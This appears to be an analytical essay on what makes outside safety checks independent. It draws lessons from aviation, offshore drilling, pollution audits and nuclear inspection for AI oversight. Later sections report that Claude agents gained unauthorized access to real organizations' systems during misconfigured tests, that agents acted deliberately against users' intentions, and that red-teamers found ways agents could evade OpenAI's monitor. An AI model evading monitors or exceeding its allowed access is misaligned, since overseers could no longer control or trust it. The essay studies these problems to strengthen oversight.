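An auditor who reads a developer's records is useful only if the developer can't influence what the auditor reports. Working for a different organization isn't enough, as BP's contractors at Macondo showed.

The independence of an outside check depends on at least six things: who appoints the checkers, who pays them, who controls the information they see, whether they have the necessary expertise, whether they can publish their findings, and whether anyone can stop the work because of those findings. A check can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Other industries have relied on outside checks for decades, and their experience shows what happens when a check falls short on one of them.

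### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, it relied on "authorized representatives", Boeing employees permitted to check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

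The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, describes four cases in which representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew of this, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked within Boeing how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how false sensor data would affect it. The representative didn't raise these questions with the FAA, and both problems later contributed to the crashes.

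Boeing had a strong commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. Emphasizing it as a new function might have led to more certification work and pilot training, and in 2013 a representative agreed with a decision not to do so. CBS News reported that a requirement for simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

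The FAA's own engineers didn't depend on Boeing for their jobs, but in several cases FAA managers overruled them and sided with the company. So an agency can employ independent experts without providing an independent check.

Delegation of this kind had looked like a success. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the final report of the National Commission that investigated the Macondo blowout, praised the FAA's use of company engineers as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. By 1991, major airline accidents had fallen to about a quarter of their 1950s rate, while the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. The arrangement may well have helped, since company engineers know their aircraft best. But in some cases the representatives broke no FAA rule by staying silent, and Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the ten-second result. The FAA mainly lacked a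 few facts, and a disclosure rule could have provided them without replacing any representatives.

### A regulator that collected the oil money

A checker can have a financial interest in the work without taking money from any company. The Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated drilling at Macondo, also collected the US government's income from offshore oil and gas. By 2010 this came to $13 billion a year, or 95% of the Department of the Interior's revenue, according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). One programme with about 900 staff handled leasing, permits and enforcement. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the National Commission's conclusion that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that Bob Graham, who co-chaired the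 Commission, said revenue had consistently taken priority over safety.

The agency also had too little expertise. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a Commission staff paper that criticized inspectors' outdated training and closeness to the industry. According to a 2010 U.S. House hearing, the agency had trouble recruiting qualified engineers and inspectors as rigs multiplied and moved into deeper water. In KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011), Graham called the regulators "consistently outmatched".

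The agency's lack of expertise then made it less independent, because it had to rely on the companies it regulated for knowledge. The Interior Department turned technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute into federal regulations, although the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the Commission that these standards were increasingly the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) adds that the agency gave companies hundreds of exemptions from its rules. The agency had no rule on the negative pressure test, whose result the crew at Macondo misread.

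Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that the government broke up the agency a month after the spill began. The Commission's chairs thought the new structure didn't go far enough, because all the divisions still reported to the same undersecretary. It is hard to say how much the agency's job of collecting revenue contributed to the disaster, since without that job it would still have lacked engineers who understood deepwater wells.

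### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Cases like these can't show how much each condition matters, because the agencies differ in so many ways. Better evidence comes from a randomized experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and making firms liable to lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

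Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept this firm.
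- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

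| What the researchers measured | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms signing up.

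Checking one audit in five was enough to make lying risky. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator treated violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its power cut off more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour only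 at plants the regulator was likely to punish.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, for instance, plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

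The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimated effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Over a longer period, the colleges might also have begun to collude with the auditors. Pollution is easy to audit because a second person can repeat the measurement. A judgment that an aircraft or an AI model is safe enough is harder to check.

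### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't meet the conditions on appointment and pay. The US nuclear industry created it nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and pays for it. Its board consists of senior executives, mostly from the utilities INPO inspects. Yet *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to make nuclear plants safer over three decades and recommends it as a partial model for the oil industry.

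As of 2010, a team of about 20 inspected each site for two weeks every two years. Some members were on loan from other plants, but never from the utility under inspection. INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5, and a 5 led to a shutdown. Once a year, its president read out all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room, and anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.

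Other bodies could penalize utilities that did badly in INPO's inspections. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for sites with good grades, and it would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and ordered more inspections, but it was not satisfied with the owner's response. INPO's concerns prompted the regulator to shut the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs.

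INPO depends on the industry as a whole but much less on any single plant. Utilities have good reason to want it to be strict, because one plant's carelessness can hurt them all, as when Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for more than 30 years. This motive gives much less protection against a mistake that all the utilities share. It is also unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants.

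Plants are probably more candid with INPO's inspectors because INPO doesn't publish its findings, but people living near a badly run plant can't learn about it from INPO. At Peach Bottom, the problems persisted despite private criticism until the regulator intervened.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has much weaker backing, because a company that leaves it can keep making chemicals. The programme began in Canada in 1985, after the Bhopal chemical leak, and now operates in 53 countries. The American Chemistry Council can expel members that don't comply, but later analysis suggests that the programme has depended more on executives pressuring one another at industry meetings. Executives do the same at INPO's annual meeting, but a utility that ignores its peers may also face higher insurance premiums or a shutdown.

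Voluntary schemes have failed badly when governments used them in place of regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The Commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Accident investigators and technical authorities

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, meets more of the conditions than INPO does. Barkett and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI because it is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. But it can only recommend changes, and it usually investigates after the harm has occurred, so it can't replace a check before launch.

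A check can be independent even inside the organization it oversees. From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years for reasons other than combat. After 129 people died on the USS *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy created a certification system called SUBSAFE. Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. By the time of the Commission's report, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate, it would have lost about 15 in that time, though better technology must explain part of the difference.

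The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended a similar arrangement for NASA. A technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, would have the sole power to waive technical requirements. Under that arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint before Challenger. NASA did set up an independent technical authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. But by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a risk of up to about 13% per flight, so it is only weak evidence about whether the reform worked.

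### The case against outsiders

Critics of outside checks argue that outsiders know less than insiders, slow the work down and make insiders feel less responsible. The first objection is the strongest, especially for AI. Barkett and colleagues concede that the expertise to evaluate the most advanced systems comes from building them, so the gap between developers and outsiders widens every year.

INPO narrowed a similar gap by matching the industry's salaries and borrowing its staff. A government agency would find it hard to match those salaries, as the Minerals Management Service did. Borrowed staff may also be lenient toward an industry they will return to, although INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests they won't always be. Much of what an outsider needs to know isn't expert knowledge. An FAA official could understand that a test pilot had taken ten seconds instead of four without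 being a better engineer than Boeing's.

Outside checks take time and money, but their direct costs can be small. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, a little under $1 million per reactor, which is about what BP was paying for each day of work at Macondo. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In both cases, though, work could continue before the check was finished. Approval before a launch can cost much more because the launch has to wait for it, which is a reason to start the review early and require approval only for the most dangerous decisions.

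An outside check can make a company feel less responsible for safety. Sagan called this social shirking, and the Macondo blowout gives the worry some support. The size of the effect probably depends on what the company has to do. If it only has to satisfy an inspector's list, it can stop thinking when the list is complete. Under the "safety case" approach, which Britain adopted offshore after the Piper Alpha fire, the company must itself identify the hazards and show how it controls them. The regulator then examines the argument, so the burden of proof stays with the company.

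Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour of offshore oil and gas work was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, where the rules were closer to this approach. Many of the same companies worked in both. This is some evidence that demanding regulators don't make companies careless. But the two regions have different conditions, and deaths at work, like the injury rates at Texas City, are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

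### A checklist

INPO's record suggests that a check can be useful without meeting all six conditions. But something else has to make up for any condition it doesn't meet, as the insurer and the regulator made up for INPO's dependence on the industry.

| Condition | What to ask | Where it was missing | Where it was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Can the company choose, promote or dismiss the checker? | Boeing employed the people who checked its designs for the FAA | Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random |
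| Pay | Does the checker, or the checker's employer, gain if the work goes ahead? | The Minerals Management Service collected revenue from the drilling it policed | Gujarat's auditors drew a flat fee from a central pool |
| Information | Can the checker get the facts without relying on the company to volunteer them? | Nobody told the FAA about the ten-second reaction | Colleges in Gujarat took their own readings without warning |
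| Expertise | Can the checker understand the work without borrowing the company's judgment? | The Minerals Management Service turned a lobby group's standards into regulations | INPO matched industry salaries |
| Publication | Can the checker publish bad news without the company's permission? | INPO kept its grades private | The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings in full |
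| Power to stop | Can someone outside the company halt the work because of the findings? | Responsible Care could only expel a member | The nuclear regulator shut Peach Bottom |

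## Which AI safeguards outside parties could own

An outside body can own a safeguard by running it or by deciding whether the developer's version is good enough. In the worked example, suppose outside reviewers find faults in one of the four internal layers, and the repairs cut that layer's failure rate in degraded periods from 50% to 25%. The chance that all four fail together falls from 0.0063 to 0.0031, the same reduction that a fifth internal layer would give. Adding a fully independent layer run by an outsider instead would cut it to 0.0006. In late 2026, nearly all outside work on AI safeguards is review, and the developer usually chooses the reviewers.

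### Thresholds and capability tests

A regulator or standards body could set thresholds without seeing trade secrets, but it would need a reliable way to measure the danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Thresholds for hacking are easier to set, since testers can watch whether a model breaks into a practice network.

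Outsiders can already judge whether a model has crossed a threshold the developer set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic still decides how to respond to such a finding.

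State institutes and nonprofits also test models before release, often with little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. This arrangement resembles the worked example's outside layer that relies on the developer's information. A tester needs the final model, enough time, and the right to publish without the developer's edits.

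A rival developer would have more expertise than any of these testers. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models. But a rival gains from bad news about a competitor and might learn its secrets, so developers could more safely lend staff to an independent body, as nuclear plant operators do.

Outside testing can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet. The partner's mistake defeated the isolation in several tests, much as a developer's own mistake would have.

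### Why safety training can hardly leave the developer

Safety training is part of the same process that makes a model useful. Developers reward a model for good answers over many rounds, and those rounds affect how capable, obliging and honest it becomes. An outsider who took over the safety part would need the model's weights, training data and reward signals, along with a large share of the developer's chips.

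Even then, later training could undo the outside trainer's work, much as a new reward weakened OpenAI's own curb on flattery in the sycophancy update. To prevent this, the outside trainer would have to control every later change to the model, which would effectively make it the developer. Models with published weights are a partial exception because anyone can give them more safety training, though anyone can also train the safety out of them.

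Outsiders can still inspect what training rewards. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Either organization could discover that a reward encourages deception, but only OpenAI could change the reward.

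### Filters that customers and cloud companies run

Filters are the easiest layer for outsiders to duplicate because they need only the text going into and out of a model. Amazon and Microsoft already offer filters to companies that use AI models through their cloud services, and a bank or hospital can add its own filter to a model it buys. These filters don't get worse when the developer rushes a launch, so they come close to the fully independent layer in the worked example.

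Filters that customers run mostly protect the customers who install them. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a route without a second filter. To stop that person, an outsider would have to filter all the traffic to the model, including the developer's own chatbot, and would see a huge number of private conversations. Cloud companies also have a financial stake in developers, since Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI. Customers can usefully add their own filters without anyone's permission, but those filters can't replace the developer's.

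### Testing the monitors at OpenAI

Monitoring internal agents requires much deeper access than filtering, because it involves reading confidential research as the agents carry it out. An outsider could hardly run the monitoring without seeing almost everything the company does. Outside testing of the monitoring is more practical, and there are now two examples.

In March, METR (2026) described an exercise in which a staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Rein found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. By METR's account, none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

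Rein then did similar work at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes this pilot, which ran from July 21 to August 11. The two could read internal code, documentation and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or evade the monitor. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

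They found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. They also measured ordinary gaps in coverage, which Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, summarizes:

- The monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the review began.
- Between 75% and 94% of agent activity by OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2%.
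- A technical fault left about 10% of the eligible coding activity unmonitored from May to July.

If the last two figures apply to the same period, OpenAI was monitoring about 89% of its coding agents' activity. OpenAI's staff had found that fault before the outside reviewers arrived and fixed it during the review. The review was still useful because it gave the public a measure of coverage that OpenAI had not been required to provide.

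The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before July 21 and left out improvements already under way. The evaluators could not establish whether any agent had exploited one particularly serious gap. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not assessed those repairs. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitor.

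That next test could borrow from the audit experiment in Gujarat. An outside body could plant harmless imitations of bad behaviour among the agents' records at random times and publish how many the monitor caught and how long staff took to respond. If the body planted 20 cases each quarter, a monitor that misses 30% of such cases on average would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching all 20. The body would need permanent access, and OpenAI's staff would have to be kept from knowing the timing.

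### Weights and the emergency shutdown

Whoever runs the computers can stop a model without understanding it. Developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, and a cloud company could shut off the machines if a regulator ordered it to. It would need to know which machines ran which models and whose orders to obey, but not see the weights. OpenAI's 35-second cut-off shows that fast shutdown is possible, but OpenAI alone decides when to use it.

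A cloud company loses revenue when it shuts down a customer, so it has a reason to delay. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so an outside switch there would need a different owner. Someone who stole control of a switch could also shut down models that hospitals or power companies rely on. Sagan saw this kind of danger in adding parts to a system. Giving an outside party the power to halt training runs and internal tests would be safer than giving it a switch for models in public use, since fewer people depend on those runs and tests from minute to minute.

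A government security agency could test how well a developer protects its model weights by trying to steal them with the developer's permission, and could then rate that protection using RAND's security levels.

### The release decision and Anthropic's risk report

An outside party cannot make a sound decision on a release without knowing the developer's argument that it is safe. Anthropic publishes such arguments in its risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim in its August 2026 report that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment.

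METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, so METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence about their successors.

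The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect any conclusion.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report about the risk that a model would automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not establish this. Part of the evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence had shown that the model couldn't do this work.

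In both cases, the developer's conclusion was plausible but its argument was inadequate. NASA's managers had also been right 24 times that the shuttle would return safely, using an argument Feynman rejected. If a regulator could refuse a release because its safety argument was inadequate, even when the conclusion was probably correct, the developer would carry the burden of proof. METR has no such power, and these reviews came out months after the reports.

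### Investigating incidents

Independent investigation seems the most practical safeguard to move outside the developer, because it happens after the harm and doesn't delay a launch. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to do this for misbehaving AI agents. Developers would log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

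The investigators would first ask what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes in training, such as a reinforcement learning run that rewarded this behaviour, and ask whether the developer's remedies would remove those causes.

To answer these questions, researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough method would be to retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, but retraining is expensive. A full investigation could take months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

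A public agency would have plenty to investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's proposed questions are mostly about the models, but a public agency could also ask about staffing, supervision and who decided to continue, as the NTSB did at Uber. It would have a legal mandate, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation.

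Just preparing to share records with an outside party can expose a gap in a developer's own review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents described in its alignment assessment. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set it had missed, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

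### Confidential reporting by staff

A developer's staff are the most likely to know that a test was skipped or an alert went unread, and their reports can reveal a weakness in any layer. A regulator could receive these reports without access to the developer's systems. It would need only a secure channel, people who understood the reports and the power to follow them up.

Some reporting channels already exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious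 risks, so a product engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law. The European Commission runs its own reporting tool for breaches of the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who take their concerns to a nonprofit evaluator, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers shows that doing so can be risky. Apollo, an evaluator working inside OpenAI, can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours but gives it some control over what Apollo can prove.

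### How the safeguards compare

The ranking below favours safeguards that outsiders could take on soon and that would still work if the developer's incentives or culture deteriorated. It is a rough judgment, and someone more worried about theft than rushed launches would rank the security of model weights higher.

| Rank | Safeguard | Most suitable outside owner | What exists in late 2026 | Gain | Feasibility | Weakest condition |
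|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident investigation | A public agency, with nonprofit evaluators | Investigations by invitation | High | High | Appointment |
| 2 | Confidential staff reporting | A regulator | Channels in California and the EU | Medium | High | Expertise |
| 3 | Capability and alignment tests | State institutes and nonprofits | Short tests before some releases | High | Medium | Information |
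| 4 | Monitoring of agents | Evaluators who test the monitor | Two three-week exercises by METR staff | High | Medium | Power to stop |
| 5 | Filters | Business customers and cloud companies | Optional extra filters | Medium | High for businesses, low for public chatbots | Pay |
| 6 | Weight security and shutdown | Cloud companies and security agencies | Mostly the developer's own controls | Medium | Medium | Pay |
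| 7 | Release veto | A regulator | Reviews that bind nobody | High | Low without new law | Power to stop |
| 8 | Thresholds | A regulator or standards body | Developers' own frameworks | High | Low until measurement improves | Expertise |
| 9 | Safety training | Nobody, though outsiders can inspect it | First inspections under way | Low | Very low | Information |

An insurer could strengthen several of these safeguards by charging higher premiums after a bad review, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. No comparable arrangement seems to exist for the leading AI developers.

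### What the law requires

The main laws require developers to document and report their safety work but leave most of the judgment to them. The laws also differ in how they treat models that a company uses internally and never sells. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

| Law | What it requires | Does it require an outside check? | Does it cover models used only internally? |
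|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Not by itself, though the code of practice asks for one | Generally not, since it applies to models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Yes, and large developers regularly send the state a summary of these risks |
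| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | No | Yes, along Californian lines |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model resembles one already known to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early. The shortage of evaluators could therefore become a lawful reason not to use any. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is the closest these laws come to an outside veto, but it applies only after the model is on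 the market.

The code can cover a model intended for the EU market while its developer is still building it, but it probably doesn't cover a research model that never goes on sale, like the one in the Hugging Face incident. California's law covers such models, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a break-in that hurt nobody may not have met it.

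At the federal level, developers have so far mostly made pledges. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues also reported a year-end deadline for hiring external auditors. If each developer picks its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. Congress could change this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a bill called the Frontier Act and a leaked alternative that Anthropic drafted. He doubted that Anthropic's version was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

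### Pachocki's call and the objections to it

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies' voluntary frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has also asked governments to set shared bars for when development should slow or stop.

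A company's chief scientist rarely asks for rules that could halt the company's own work. The rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request isn't purely a sacrifice, but judging by the race model, binding every competitor is the purpose of a common rule.

Cotra's essay raises the most basic problem with the proposal, which is that an auditor can't enforce a standard nobody knows how to measure. She thinks companies' current claims are too vague for anyone to verify or refute. She wants outsiders to first produce and publish far more evidence, detailed enough for rival companies to copy good methods and for scientists to judge the evaluators. However, some useful standards don't depend on measuring a model's intentions. For instance, a regulator could require a developer to monitor at least 99% of its agents' activity, and Rein and Kaufman have shown that outsiders can estimate the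 monitored share in three weeks.

Secrecy limits how much anyone can publish, and every evaluator who holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. OpenAI went further and had Rein and Kaufman work on site with an escort, using only OpenAI devices that never left the premises. This protects secrets well, but it makes the evaluators depend on the company for their desks and computers.

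Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The same METR employee tested the monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the Hugging Face incident and will assess OpenAI's largest training run. If METR misunderstands some kind of danger, it may miss that danger at every company and so become a common cause of failure for the whole industry. Finding experienced people and getting developers to let them in may be bigger obstacles than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, more than two-thirds of INPO's 2010 budget, though donors may pay it over several years.

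METR relies on donations, not developers, for its income, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

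Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill and still publish embarrassing findings. The reviews can't show whether METR softened or left out others. The terms are also improving. Since October 15, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic's internal systems close to that of its own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in Japanese). In METR's November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing material mattered.

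Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the developers. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps its clients adopt Claude. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

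A developer could also use an outside review to shift blame. After an accident, it might point out that METR had agreed the risk was low, just as BP pointed to Halliburton's expertise. Evaluators can make this harder by stating what they didn't examine, as METR does. Laws can also make it harder by keeping the developer liable whatever an auditor concluded.

Giving this power to governments has its own dangers. A state that wants the best AI for its army, or wants to stay ahead of another country, may judge models leniently. A state that can block releases could also threaten to block those of a company it dislikes. Developers may capture the state, and Anthropic's draft bill shows how early they can get involved in writing the rules. Pachocki's mixture of auditors, agencies and international bodies would make it harder for any one government or company to control every check. But his essay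 doesn't settle who would choose and pay the auditors, and in Gujarat the old audit system failed while the plants chose and paid their own auditors.
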